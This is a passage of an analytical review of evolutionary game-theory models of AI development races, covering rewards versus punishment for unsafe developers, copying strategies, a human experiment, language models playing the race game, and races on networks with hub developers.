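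An arrow diagram can look the same for a true cycle and a chance-driven one, but raising the selection intensity β distinguishes them. With very strong selection in the true cycle, a single loner always takes over a population of defectors, a single defector always takes over a population of cooperators, and a single cooperator takes over a population of loners half the time. If exploration is also rare, the population spends half its time as all loners and a quarter each as all defectors and all cooperators. In the chance-driven reward example at p_r = 0.75, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 increases the number of rewarder newcomers needed to overturn an all-unsafe population from 130 to about 290 million.

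### Reward against punishment

Han and colleagues compare the two incentives over a range of values for s_α and s_β.

| Zone | Rewards | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Safety prevails, with almost everyone AS | Safety prevails, with AS and PS sharing the population |
| Dilemma | Less unsafe development if rewards are costly but highly efficient | Less unsafe development over a wider range of costs and effects |
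| Innovation | Unsafe development continues | Cheap, strong punishment can suppress unsafe development |

Punishment usually works at least as well as rewards in the dilemma zone because slowing an unsafe rival makes unsafe development less profitable, while rewards can only make a safe alternative more attractive. With s_α = s_β = 1 and p_r = 0.75, adding punishers cuts the time spent unsafe from 96% to 49%, whereas adding rewarders cuts it only to 92%. That small improvement comes from giving unsafe developers a second safe type to try.

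Rewards do better when s_α and s_β are both large and s_β is much larger than s_α, as in the main example. These speeds are hard to imagine in practice, since a company would have to make a rival four times as fast while its own project went backwards.

In the innovation zone, efficient rewarders can still take over an unsafe population, but always-safe developers then replace them and unsafe developers return. Rewards do not cause over-regulation here because imitation removes the developers who give them, and Han and colleagues count this as a success. Yet with s_α = 1.5 and s_β = 3, the developers would have earned more if they had all remained rewarders.

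#### Punishers and rewarders together

In a population with all four types, punishers also displace rewarders. A punisher always plays SAFE, so it collects rewards without giving any, as an always-safe developer does. Han and colleagues report about as much unsafe development as when punishers are present without rewarders, and conclude that punishment is more likely than reward to prevail if developers are left to organise themselves.

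A recalculation supports this for moderate incentives. With s_α = s_β = 1 and p_r = 0.75, the population is unsafe 47% of the time with all four types and 49% without rewarders. Rewarders make a much larger difference under the stronger incentives of the main example, where the population is unsafe about 9% of the time with all four types, 31% without rewarders and 20% without punishers. The population leaves the unsafe state most easily through rewarders, and punishers then make it less likely to return.

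### If nobody knows the risk

Han and colleagues advise rewarding safe developers when the risk is unknown, mainly because they find that rewards do not suppress unsafe development in the innovation zone. They add that the advice fits historical experience with rewards in British innovation policy and proposals for encouraging Covid-19 vaccines.

The historical comparison is loose because the cited British study, by Burrell and Kelly, is about public rewards. A government that pays for safety does not have to win the race itself, so free-riders cannot drive it out as they drive out rewarders in the model.

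When the setback probability is uncertain, the choice between punishment and rewards also depends on how likely each possible value is. Suppose the probability is either 0.1 or 0.75, punishment would make every developer safe, and rewards would change nothing. If the probability is 0.1, punishment lowers each developer's payoff per round by 18.3, from 69.3 when all are unsafe to 51 when all are safe. If it is 0.75, punishment raises each developer's payoff by 31.75. Punishment has the higher expected payoff unless the lower probability is more than about 63% likely to be the true one. Counting harm to outsiders would strengthen the case for punishment.

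Han, Santos and colleagues later summarized their work in *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development*. They acknowledge that rewards and punishments are much harder to apply correctly in an AI race than in ordinary cooperation problems, and present voluntary commitments as a way around this difficulty.

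## Developers who copy their rival's last move, and the experimental evidence

The conditionally safe type (CS) from the first race model responds to a rival by changing its own behaviour, whereas punishers and rewarders change the rival's speed. CS plays SAFE in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. Han and colleagues included it because companies and countries that see a rival cutting corners may do the same to avoid falling behind.

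Fernández Domingos and Han added a second copying type, conditionally antisocial safe (CAS), which opens with UNSAFE and then copies its rival's last move. CS is tit-for-tat, and CAS differs only in its first move. Two CS developers always stay safe with each other, and two CAS developers always stay unsafe. When CS meets CAS, they swap actions every round, with exactly one of them safe at a time.

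### Retaliation that comes too late

Tit-for-tat is famous for protecting cooperation in repeated games. In a 67-round Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two cooperators might earn 3 each per round, two defectors 1 each, and a lone defector 5 while the other player earns nothing. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 66, for a total of 71. Two tit-for-tat players earn 3 each in every round, for a total of 201 each.

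In the early race, one round is enough to decide the winner, because a CS developer never makes up the half step that it loses in the first round to an always-unsafe rival (AU). The AU developer takes the whole prize, and retaliation costs it only some market income. With the usual values and no detection, it earns 152.4(1 − p_r) per round against an always-safe rival (AS) and 152.0(1 − p_r) against CS. (These and the other worked figures below are calculations from the published payoffs, unless a source is named.)

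CS gains little for itself either. Against AU it earns 1.98 per round, compared with 0.6 for AS, but it would earn 51 with a safe rival. CS is risk-dominant over AU if p_r is above 0.769, and AS is risk-dominant over AU if p_r is above 0.775.

The late race is much closer to an ordinary repeated game, since losing the first of a million rounds hardly matters. Without detection, CS earns about 2 against AU, the full income of an unsafe developer, while AS earns 0.6. This explains the large difference between their risk-dominance thresholds, which are 0.25 for CS and 0.64 for AS.

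CS can also form a stable mixture with AU, even without detection. An AU developer earns 2(1 − p_r) against either type, while a CS developer earns 1 against CS and 2 against AU. For any p_r between zero and one half, each type earns more than the other when it is rare, so the population settles at an AU share of 1 − 2p_r. At p_r = 0.35, 30% of developers are AU and everyone earns 1.3.

More than 30% of the work in this mixture is unsafe, because CS developers also play UNSAFE when they meet AU. Only meetings between two CS developers are safe, and these make up 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of all meetings. Counting only the developers who would cut corners on their own initiative would therefore greatly understate the amount of corner-cutting.

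### Unsafe work without the risk

These late-race results depend on a questionable assumption. In the payoff matrix of Han and colleagues, AU's payoff against CS is multiplied by 1 − p_r, its chance of escaping a setback, but CS's payoff against AU is not, although CS plays UNSAFE in every round after the first. In the model's own description, the chance of a setback rises in proportion to the share of unsafe rounds, which would give CS almost the same risk as AU.

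In the early race this makes no real difference, since CS has only 1.98 to lose. In the late race, adding the missing risk lowers CS's payoff against AU from 2 to 2(1 − p_r). CS is then risk-dominant if

1 + 2(1 − p_r) > 4(1 − p_r),

which means that p_r must be above one half instead of one quarter.

One half is also the point at which all-safe development starts to give developers a higher payoff than all-unsafe development. The two thresholds are equal at every level of detection. With detection in 30% of rounds, for instance, both are 0.45, whereas the published threshold for CS is 0.23. When the missing risk is included, CS prevails over AU exactly where safety is better for the developers, and the stable mixture of CS and AU disappears.

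This weakens the case for encouraging risk-taking in a late race. Without detection, that case depended on CS keeping developers safe at levels of risk where they would earn more if they were all unsafe. The correction does not remove this reversed dilemma everywhere, because AS can still cause it when there is enough detection.

Han and colleagues come close to this result in their variant with shared setbacks. They find that if an unsafe developer's setback makes its rival lose everything too, the threshold for CS is the same as the threshold for the developers' collective interest. They present this as a consequence of disasters that spread, but the same formula follows if CS bears the risk of its own unsafe work.

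### Putting people in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in a short version of the race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished the experiment, and their main analysis covers 338. A computer paired participants at random, and each played a company competing for technological supremacy.

In each round, both participants chose SAFE or UNSAFE at the same time. SAFE moved a participant forward one step, and UNSAFE one and a half. Each earned 1 point if both chose SAFE and 2 points if both chose UNSAFE. If their choices differed, the one who chose UNSAFE earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6. After each round, they saw each other's choices, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

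The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth round on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which made the expected length nine rounds. Whoever had taken more steps by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied participants split the points. A winner then risked losing everything earned in the race. The probability of this loss was the share of rounds in which the winner had played UNSAFE, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A loser faced no such risk, so the experiment shares the assumption that favours CS in the late race.

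The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance. They expected that people would play SAFE more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's willingness to gamble would affect how often they played UNSAFE. They measured this willingness before the race by offering a choice of six bets, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70.

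Neither prediction held. From the second round on, participants chose UNSAFE 55.8% of the time at the 60% maximum and 56.4% at the 90% maximum. Their choice of bet did not predict their behaviour in the race.

The researchers ran the 10% condition months after the other two, once an updated model had predicted clearer differences at low risk. Participants in this condition chose UNSAFE 64.0% of the time, which differed significantly from each of the other conditions in simple tests. However, those tests treat the two members of a pair as independent, although each was reacting to the other. The groups also differed in other ways because of the delay. About 69% of participants in the 10% condition were from South Africa, compared with 23% at the 60% maximum and 43% at the 90% maximum. In a regression that accounts for pairs, nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between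 conditions are not significant.

A ninefold increase in the maximum risk had at most a modest effect. People may have found the risk hard to weigh because it built up slowly and took effect only at the end. The stakes were also small, since a setback cost a winner little more than £2.

### Did people copy their rivals?

The data supported neither prediction, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was a response to the rival's last move. If a participant had just played SAFE, the odds of switching to UNSAFE were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had just played UNSAFE rather than SAFE. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. Participants who opened with UNSAFE were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

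The evidence is weaker for the pattern in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. When both participants had just played SAFE, being one step further ahead was associated with about 26% lower odds of playing UNSAFE. This association is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After playing UNSAFE themselves, participants who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to play UNSAFE again than those behind. A simpler regression that does not separate these cases finds no clear link between position and playing UNSAFE.

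Part of the difficulty is that playing UNSAFE puts people ahead, so those in the lead are disproportionately people who like to play UNSAFE. This selection effect could hide a real tendency to relax when leading. An experiment could settle this by giving randomly chosen participants a head start.

Even the effect of the rival's last move is less certain than the main analysis suggests. In the preregistered regression, which gives each pair its own baseline level of unsafe play, the effect is less than half as large and just misses significance (p = 0.057). The strongest predictor in that regression is the participant's own last move, and people who had just played UNSAFE were less likely to play it again. One interpretation is that pairs differ in their general level of unsafe play, and that part of the effect in the main analysis comes from this difference rather than from copying. But the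 computer matched strangers at random, so two participants may have become alike by copying each other, and a baseline for each pair would hide some of that copying.

The researchers acknowledge that these findings are exploratory and that a statistical link between successive moves does not show that one caused the other. The predictors also explain little of what people did. *Humans Are More Diverse*, which both experimenters co-wrote, reanalysed the human data with a machine-learning method that predicted choices from the last moves, the gap in progress, the maximum risk and the round number. The rival's last move was by far the most informative of these, but the method's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on SAFE and UNSAFE choices, was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

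Copying is still a plausible part of the explanation, because it is common in other repeated games. Fernández Domingos and Han note that researchers often infer strategies like tit-for-tat from how people play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Humans Are More Diverse* sorts the human participants into four rough groups. Half are closest to a group that opens aggressively and then reciprocates, much like CAS, and 39% are closest to a group that starts cautiously. The groups are not well separated, so these shares describe the participants only loosely.

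### Half a step is enough

To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model of the experimental game with four types: AS, AU, CS and CAS. The next table shows each type's expected total payoff against each rival, first with a maximum risk of 60% and then with 90%. Where a cell has only one figure, it applies to both risk levels.

| | With AS | With AU | With CS | With CAS |
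|---|---|---|---|---|
| AS | 59 | 5.4 | 59 | 8.6 |
| AU | 48.6 / 12.2 | 27.2 / 6.8 | 47.4 / 11.8 | 27.2 / 6.8 |
| CS | 59 | 16.6 | 59 | 26.6 / 22.4 |
| CAS | 101.8 / 97.4 | 27.2 / 6.8 | 61.6 / 46.6 | 27.2 / 6.8 |

When AS and AU are the only strategies, an all-safe population can keep AU out if the maximum risk is above 0.515, and an all-unsafe population can keep AS out if the maximum risk is below 0.921.

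CAS can invade a population of AS developers at any level of risk. Against an AS developer, a CAS developer plays UNSAFE in the first round and then copies its rival's safe behaviour to the end, so it finishes half a step ahead and takes all 100 points. In a nine-round race, one UNSAFE round carries one ninth of the maximum risk of a setback, so even if that maximum is 90%, the CAS developer's risk is only 10%. It earns 97.4 points on average, compared with 59 for an AS developer with a safe rival.

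The defeat of AS does little damage at first, because a CAS developer among AS ones is safe in eight of nine rounds. The damage comes later, when CAS developers start to meet each other and are unsafe throughout. The result also depends on the assumption that whoever is ahead, by any margin, takes the whole prize. If companies with nearly equal products shared a market nearly equally, a developer would gain very little from one unsafe round.

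CS does better than AS against CAS because it copies CAS's unsafe opening move. In the second round CS plays UNSAFE while CAS plays SAFE, which brings them level. They keep alternating in this way, so they tie if the race has an even number of rounds and CAS wins if the number is odd. By the end of the race, CAS has played UNSAFE in about half the rounds and carries a substantial risk. At the 90% maximum, CAS earns 46.6 against CS, less than the 59 that two CS developers earn with each other, so CAS cannot invade CS.

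CS can also invade an unsafe population at the 90% maximum, because it loses the race to AU. It stays half a step behind throughout, collects its earnings from each round and never faces a setback. CS earns 16.6 this way, while two AU developers earn only 6.8 each because they tie and both face the full risk. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that deliberately staying behind is safer than winning in this case. This is true only because the rules exempt losers from setbacks. If a loser carried the risk of its own unsafe rounds, CS would earn about 3.3 against AU and could no longer invade it directly, although it could still invade CAS.

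At the 60% maximum, CAS has a very small advantage over CS in the model. A CAS developer earns 61.6 among CS developers, who earn 59, and a CS developer earns 26.6 among CAS developers, who earn 27.2. If the maximum were above about 65%, CS would have the advantage in both comparisons. One of the experiment's three conditions happened to be close to the point where the advantage switches to CS.

### Predictions and observations

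If developers respond strongly to payoffs, these small advantages produce extreme results. *Humans Are More Diverse* gives the model's predictions at its reference setting, where the selection intensity β is 2. The table compares these predictions with what participants did and with a recalculation at β = 0.01 and an exploration rate μ of 0.05, which Fernández Domingos and Han report as the best fit.

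| Maximum risk | Observed unsafe play | Predicted at β = 2 | Recalculated at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 99.2% | 88% |
| 60% | 56% | 98.0% | 64% |
| 90% | 56% | 1.9% | 37% |

The strong-selection model fits the participants' behaviour badly. It predicts that unsafe play collapses between the 60% and 90% conditions, but participants' behaviour did not change. The near-tie at 60% does not explain the mismatch, because the model clearly favours CS at 90%, where more than half of all choices were still UNSAFE.

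A close fit at the weaker setting is weak evidence for the model's account of why people play UNSAFE, because the model can come close to the observed shares simply by making developers copy each other almost at random. If payoffs had no influence at all, the model would predict exactly 50% unsafe play at every level of risk. Swapping the labels SAFE and UNSAFE turns AS into AU and CS into CAS, so when all four types are equally common, half of all moves must be unsafe. The observed shares of 56% to 64% are not far from that.

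Fernández Domingos and Han report that the fitted model captures the direction of the differences between conditions, including the small gap between the two higher risks. The recalculation, however, gives a large gap between those two conditions, and at all three levels of risk its predictions are further from the observed averages than a constant 50% would be. With β = 0.001 it would give 58%, 52% and 47%, which are closer to those averages. The recalculation assumes a very large population, whereas the researchers use 100 developers and compare the model with median behaviour instead of the average. Still, a model in which payoffs have very little influence seems to fit the averages better.

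The experiment also differs from the evolutionary model in a more basic way. In the model, developers play many races, see who does well and adopt the more successful strategy. Each participant in the experiment played one race against one rival and learned nothing about how other pairs had fared. Participants could copy a rival's last move, but they could not imitate a successful strategy. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about which strategies people bring to a race, but almost none about which would spread. To test that, people would have to play many races with changing rivals and see the results of others.

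### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* reports how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, played the same game. The experiments show whether the payoffs lead different models to similar behaviour, but not how one model's strategy fares against another's, because the same model ran both companies in each two-player race.

The researchers first checked whether a model could follow the game. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, 41 questions in several wordings and collected 685 answers.

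| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recalling the rules | 97.4% |
| Working out the final result | 53.3% |
| Reconstructing the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Updating the state after a round | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

This model's errors came from failing to keep track of the race, not from getting the rules wrong. A copying strategy uses only the rival's last move, but deciding whether to copy requires estimating who is ahead and how much risk has built up. Giving the model the result of the relevant calculation raised its accuracy from 52% to 76%.

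The check covered only this one model, so we can infer little from it about the newer and mostly much stronger systems in the main comparison, which may follow the game far better. The researchers interpreted those systems' behaviour without first running the same test on them, even though their paper argues for doing so.

#### Seven models, several policies

The main comparison covers the first five rounds of two-player races played by seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. GPT-5-nano chose UNSAFE 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Humans chose it 56% of the time, which put them in the middle.

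The language models also differed in how they responded to the maximum risk. GPT-5-nano chose UNSAFE between 12% and 15% of the time at every risk level. Gemini 3 Flash chose UNSAFE every time when the maximum risk was 10%, 72% of the time when it was 60%, and 54% of the time when it was 90%. After the first round, Claude Opus 5 chose UNSAFE in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. It came closest of the language models to the sharp switch that the evolutionary model predicts under strong selection, and no human group behaved like it.

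Similar rates of unsafe choices can come from different ways of playing. GPT-5.4-nano made almost the same share of unsafe choices as humans, but the rival's last move accounts for only 7% of the information that helps predict its choices, compared with 48% for humans. Claude Sonnet 5 made unsafe choices far less often than humans, but its figure of 51% is close to theirs.

The figure for Claude Opus 5 is 43%, but the researchers warn against reading it as copying. Both companies in a race were played by the same model, faced the same maximum risk, and reacted to it in the same way. The rival's last move therefore predicts the model's next one even if the model ignores its rival. The same problem could affect the other models to a lesser degree, and racing each model against a scripted opponent would avoid it.

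People's play varied much more than any single model's. When the researchers grouped similar sequences of play, they found eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among the human participants, while three covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's races. Replacing human participants with language models in such experiments could therefore be misleading, because a population's evolution depends on which strategies are present at the start. For example, a simulated population in which everyone opens safely may never contain the CAS developer that would disrupt it.

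#### The same game in other words

Changing the description of the game also changed how models played, even when the rules and payoffs stayed the same. In one test, the researchers told the story of the race in eight different ways and replaced the words SAFE and UNSAFE with the letters P and Q. When P stood for SAFE, Qwen2.5-7B played differently under six of the stories than under an abstract description, by as much as 34 percentage points, but the story made no difference when Q stood for SAFE. Swapping the letters should not affect a player who understands the game. The model had failed the comprehension questions for this version, so its moves probably reflect how it handles letters more than its attitude to safety.

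When the race was presented as a competition between technology companies, the same model never chose UNSAFE at any level of risk, so a researcher who tried only this wording might have concluded that it was reliably cautious. The evolutionary model predicts nearly universal unsafe play at the two lower risk levels, though the results are not strictly comparable because one describes a single model's answers and the other a population shaped by selection.

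Descriptions of the decision-maker had the largest effects. The researchers told models that the company's executive had one of six attitudes to risk, from very cautious to very bold. Changing the description from very cautious to very bold raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among human participants, the bet they chose before the race had almost no correlation with unsafe play (−0.015). But the bet measures an attitude that people already had, while the description is closer to an instruction. It would be fairer to give human participants the same descriptions and see how far they followed them.

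## Larger races and networks of competitors

The races described so far have two entrants, drawn from a population in which any developer is equally likely to meet any other. In reality, several companies may compete for the same prize, and each has its own set of rivals. Han and colleagues analysed larger races in the supplement to their first paper on the race game. Later work kept the two-entrant race but placed the developers on networks.

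### Three or more entrants

Suppose that k of the N entrants in a race are always safe and the rest are always unsafe. They divide the market in proportion to their speeds, which add up to k + s(N − k). Without detection, market income per round, after the safety cost, is therefore

safe: b/[k + s(N − k)] − c

unsafe: sb/[k + s(N − k)].

If all N developers are safe, they split the prize and each gets B/(NW) per round. If only k are safe, the N − k unsafe developers finish first and each get sB/[(N − k)W] per round, while the safe ones get no prize. An unsafe developer keeps its earnings with probability 1 − p_r, as before.

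The next table applies the usual numbers to a race with five entrants. (These and the other worked figures below are calculations from the published payoffs, unless a source is named.)

| Unsafe entrants out of five | Each safe entrant earns | Each unsafe entrant earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8 | – |
| 1 | −0.27 | 151.1(1 − p_r) |
| 2 | −0.33 | 76.0(1 − p_r) |
| 3 | −0.38 | 50.9(1 − p_r) |
| 4 | −0.43 | 38.4(1 − p_r) |
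| 5 | – | 30.8(1 − p_r) |

In a race of five, a single unsafe developer keeps the four safe ones from winning the prize, and further unsafe entrants hardly change what the safe ones earn. Han and colleagues point out that a larger race is more likely to include an unsafe developer. If 10% of developers are unsafe, a safe developer has a 90% chance of facing no unsafe rivals in a race of two, but only a 66% chance in a race of five.

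#### The new threshold

Risk dominance, which determines the type that takes over more easily in a large finite population, now depends on every possible mix of entrants. During a takeover, the safe share of the population passes through all values between zero and one. Averaged over this range, a developer is equally likely to have any number of safe rivals from 0 to N − 1. We can therefore find the risk-dominant type by adding up each type's payoffs over all the possible mixes and comparing the totals.

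In the early race only the prize matters. A safe developer wins a share of it in just one case, when all its rivals are safe too, so its total is B/(NW). An unsafe developer always wins a share, which is the whole prize if it is the only unsafe entrant, half if there are two, and so on. Always-safe developers (AS) are risk-dominant if

B/(NW) > (1 − p_r)(sB/W)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N),

which gives

p_r > 1 − 1/[sN(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)].

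With two entrants, this threshold is the familiar 1 − 1/(3s). The next table shows the threshold for s = 1.5, along with 1 − 1/(sN), the risk below which a lone unsafe developer can invade a large safe population.

| Entrants | All-safe pays more if p_r is above | Unsafe newcomers spread if p_r is below | AS is risk-dominant if p_r is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
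| 5 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The collective threshold stays at 1 − 1/s for any number of entrants N, because all-safe and all-unsafe groups both split the prize N ways. The dilemma zone therefore grows only by taking over part of the compliance zone. Han and colleagues write in their main text that the compliance zone disappears, but by their formula it still covers risks above 0.94 with five entrants.

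Safety becomes more fragile as more developers enter the race, even in or near the compliance zone. At p_r = 0.9, safety spreads in two-entrant races once about 17% of developers are safe, but with five entrants the threshold is about 88%.

These results assume that a disaster destroys the prize for everyone. If the remaining entrants could carry on and win it, and unsafe developers suffered setbacks independently, the five-entrant threshold would fall from 0.94 to about 0.80. The results also depend on a single winner taking the whole prize. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* suggests that advanced AI may support several coexisting solutions, in which case one unsafe entrant would harm its rivals less.

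The formula also assumes that the population is much larger than any one race. Han and colleagues draw groups of five from 100 developers, so some safe developers race only against other safe developers and do well. If five leading labs are the whole population and all enter the same race, a single unsafe lab leaves no successful safe lab to copy. The unsafe lab then earns more than the others at any setback probability below one, so imitation favours it.

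Experiments do not yet show whether extra competitors have this effect on behaviour. In the three- to five-player races with language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*, adding competitors did not affect all the models in the same way.

#### Larger late races

Han and colleagues find that in the late race, adding entrants widens the range of risks over which developers do better if all of them are unsafe than if all are safe. Without detection, developers do better under all-safe development only if the risk p_r is above Nc/b, where N is the number of entrants. For b = 6 and c = 1, the values Han and colleagues use for larger races, this threshold rises from 0.33 with two entrants to 0.83 with five.

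This happens because the market stays the same size while every safe entrant pays the full safety cost. With the usual b = 4, five safe developers would each receive 0.8 per round and pay 1 for safety, so they would lose money at any level of risk. A real market might grow as companies enter it, or companies might share the cost of safety research.

The published threshold at which conditionally safe developers (CS) prevail over unsafe ones is c/b, or 0.17 here, regardless of the number of entrants. The range in which CS keeps developers safe even though they would all earn more if all were unsafe therefore grows from 0.17–0.33 to 0.17–0.83. This again assumes that CS developers risk no setback when they do unsafe work. If they do bear that risk, their threshold becomes Nc/b and the range disappears.

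### When setbacks are shared

In Han and colleagues' variant with shared setbacks, a safe developer loses a fraction γ of its payoff when its unsafe rival suffers a setback, so it keeps a fraction 1 − γp_r of its payoff on average. At γ = 0 a setback affects only the unsafe developer, and at γ = 1 the safe developer loses its whole payoff too.

The early-race thresholds stay the same in larger races. In the late race, the thresholds at which safety prevails rise with γ. The next table is for two entrants, b = 4 and detection in 30% of rounds.

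| Share of payoff lost by a safe rival (γ) | All-safe pays more if p_r is above | AS prevails over AU if p_r is above | CS prevails over AU if p_r is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

The first row shows the reversed dilemma described earlier. When setbacks are fully shared, the conflict is the opposite, and always-unsafe developers (AU) prevail over AS between 0.45 and 0.54 even though all-safe development would yield a higher payoff.

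In this variant, unsafe developers still do not harm each other. If instead any setback ruined every entrant, and each unsafe entrant could cause one independently, five unsafe developers would all avoid ruin with probability (1 − p_r)^5. In an early race, all-safe development would then have a higher payoff than all-unsafe development once p_r exceeded 1 − (1/s)^(1/5), or about 0.08, but AS would become risk-dominant only above 0.88. With two entrants, these thresholds would be 0.18 and 0.71. Shared disasters would therefore lower both thresholds but leave a dilemma at almost every level of risk, particularly in large races.

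### Imitation on a network

In a network model, each developer is a node, and links join it to the developers it races against. In the simplest versions, it can imitate only those rivals, so strategies spread from neighbour to neighbour. Two developers with the same strategy can earn very different amounts because they have different rivals.

If every developer has the same number of links, L, mathematicians can work out the average effect under weak selection. *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games* derives an equation for developers who compare themselves with one random neighbour, as in the Fermi rule. For two types, it implies that safety spreads if

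(L − 2) × (safe payoff − unsafe payoff) + (R + S − T − P) > 0,

where the payoffs in the first bracket are those in a well-mixed population with the same shares. The second bracket is positive exactly when safety is risk-dominant. The network therefore gives an extra push to the risk-dominant type but does not change which type that is. With four links each, the early race is bistable for p_r between about 0.71 and 0.86, instead of 0.665 and 0.992.

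The level of risk above which safety has the advantage depends on how developers imitate each other. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, review a rule under which a developer looks at all its neighbours and copies one with a probability proportional to that neighbour's success. The payoffs between developers of the same type, R and P, then count (L + 1)/(L − 1) times as much as the others. With four links, this lowers the threshold from 0.78 to about 0.70.

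*Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024) extends such equations to races with more than two developers, again under weak selection and with the same number of links for each developer. Nowak and colleagues report that few exact results exist for networks where some developers have many more links than others, so researchers mostly rely on simulation.

### Lattices and hubs

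In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020; journal version 2022), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues simulated the two-entrant race on several networks. Developers were either always safe or always unsafe, with starting strategies assigned at random. The simulations used the usual payoffs and a selection intensity β of 1.

The first comparison was between a well-mixed population of 100 developers and a square lattice of 1,024, each linked to four neighbours. The results were almost the same, except that a little safe development survived on the lattice near the top of the early dilemma zone, where the well-mixed population had none. Giving each developer on the lattice eight neighbours made no real difference.

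They then tried scale-free networks, in which most developers have few links and a few hubs have very many. The number of developers with k links falls roughly as 1/k³. Each network had 1,000 developers with four links on average, and each result came from 25 runs on each of 10 networks. In the Barabási–Albert version, each new developer links to two existing ones and is more likely to choose those that already have many links. In the Dorogovtsev–Mendes–Samukhin version, each new developer picks a random link and connects to the developers at both ends. This creates many triangles, so a developer's rivals are often each other's rivals.

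| Zone | Result on scale-free networks |
|---|---|
| Early compliance | Safety prevails, as before |
| Early dilemma | Much less unsafe development at higher risks, little change at low risks |
| Early innovation | Unsafe development still prevails |
| Late race, all-unsafe pays more | More unsafe development than in equal networks |
| Late race, all-safe pays more | Sometimes more unsafe development too |

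The changes were larger in networks with many triangles. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that unequal connections reduce the need for regulation, since developers more often do what benefits them most as a group. The extra unsafe work in the late race is a drawback, however, for anyone concerned about harm to outsiders.

#### Why hubs make a difference

Cimpeanu and colleagues add up each developer's payoffs over all its races, so a hub with many rivals usually has a high total and its neighbours copy it. In the early race, with p_r = 0.5 and detection in half of all rounds, an unsafe hub with 40 links earns about 3,020 when its neighbours are safe, but its total falls to 1,530 as they copy it. A safe hub's total rises as its neighbours copy it, reaching 2,040 once they all have.

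When each hub's neighbours share its strategy, a safe hub therefore looks more successful than an unsafe one. Comparing the two hubs amounts to comparing all-safe with all-unsafe development, so imitation between such hubs pushes developers towards their collective interest. This works only if a safe hub keeps enough safe neighbours at the start. If all its neighbours are unsafe, it earns only 72, less than some developers with two links, and will probably copy one of them.

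The benefit of unequal networks almost vanishes when Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's total payoff by its number of links. Hubs then have no automatic advantage, and the results resemble those for lattices. The benefit thus depends on developers copying whoever earns most in total rather than per race. A small company might copy a giant because of its profits, but it might also copy a smaller rival that gets a better return on each product.

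### Fixing the hubs as safe

If others copy the most connected developers, a regulator might need to control only a few. To test this, Cimpeanu and colleagues made developers permanently safe, starting with the most connected, until they had done so for the top 10%.

In the early dilemma zone, at p_r = 0.5, fixing the hubs sharply reduced unsafe development. Fixing developers with a moderate number of links helped less, and the benefit soon levelled off. Fixing the same 10% in reverse order produced no such sharp early improvement. In the innovation zone, at p_r = 0.1, unsafe development declined much more gradually, so the policy did less to suppress risk-taking where it is favoured in the model.

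The late race was far more sensitive. With detection in 60% of rounds, fixing only the largest hub, or 0.1% of the population, made everyone safe in most runs. This happened both at p_r = 0.3, where all-safe development has the higher payoff, and at p_r = 0.1, where it does not. A cautious policy could therefore stifle innovation by controlling one company.

The effect of making some developers permanently safe depends heavily on which ones are chosen. In a well-mixed population, making 10% of developers permanently safe had very little effect on the rest. On the networks with many triangles, doing the same to a random tenth of the hubs was not enough either. Even adding 10 million to these hubs' payoffs, so that any neighbour that compared itself with them would copy them, brought only a slight improvement. A network of this size probably has only a dozen or so hubs, so a tenth of them is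 one or two developers.

The simulations also do not model what keeps a fixed hub safe. A safe hub surrounded by unsafe rivals gives up most of its income, so in practice a government would have to compel it to stay safe or compensate it for the loss.

### Do AI companies form such a network?

Cimpeanu and colleagues acknowledge that the real network of AI developers is uncertain. They cite evidence that links between firms and between researchers are very unequal, but much of it concerns collaboration, and two companies that publish research together are not necessarily competing for the same prize.

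If five leading labs all compete with each other, each has four links. This network is a well-mixed population with no hubs, however large the companies are, so the results for scale-free networks do not apply. Hubs appear only if each lab also competes with many smaller companies that have few other rivals.

For example, suppose four of the five labs are unsafe and one is safe, and each has its own group of small rivals that all copy it. At p_r = 0.5 and 50% detection, the safe lab earns 51 from each follower but almost nothing against the other labs. An unsafe lab earns about 38 from each follower and 190 in total against the other labs. The safe lab therefore earns more overall only if each lab has at least 15 followers, because its extra earnings from followers must make up for the unsafe lab's advantage against the other labs.

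The model also treats every link as a separate race with its own prize. A hub with 40 links runs 40 races at full speed, without dividing its staff or computing power between them. This is reasonable for a large company selling specialised AI in many markets, but less so for the leading labs, which put much of their effort into general-purpose systems and compete for many of those markets with the same product. Their contest is closer to one race with several entrants, where a single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the others.

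## Developers evolving alongside users, media and regulators

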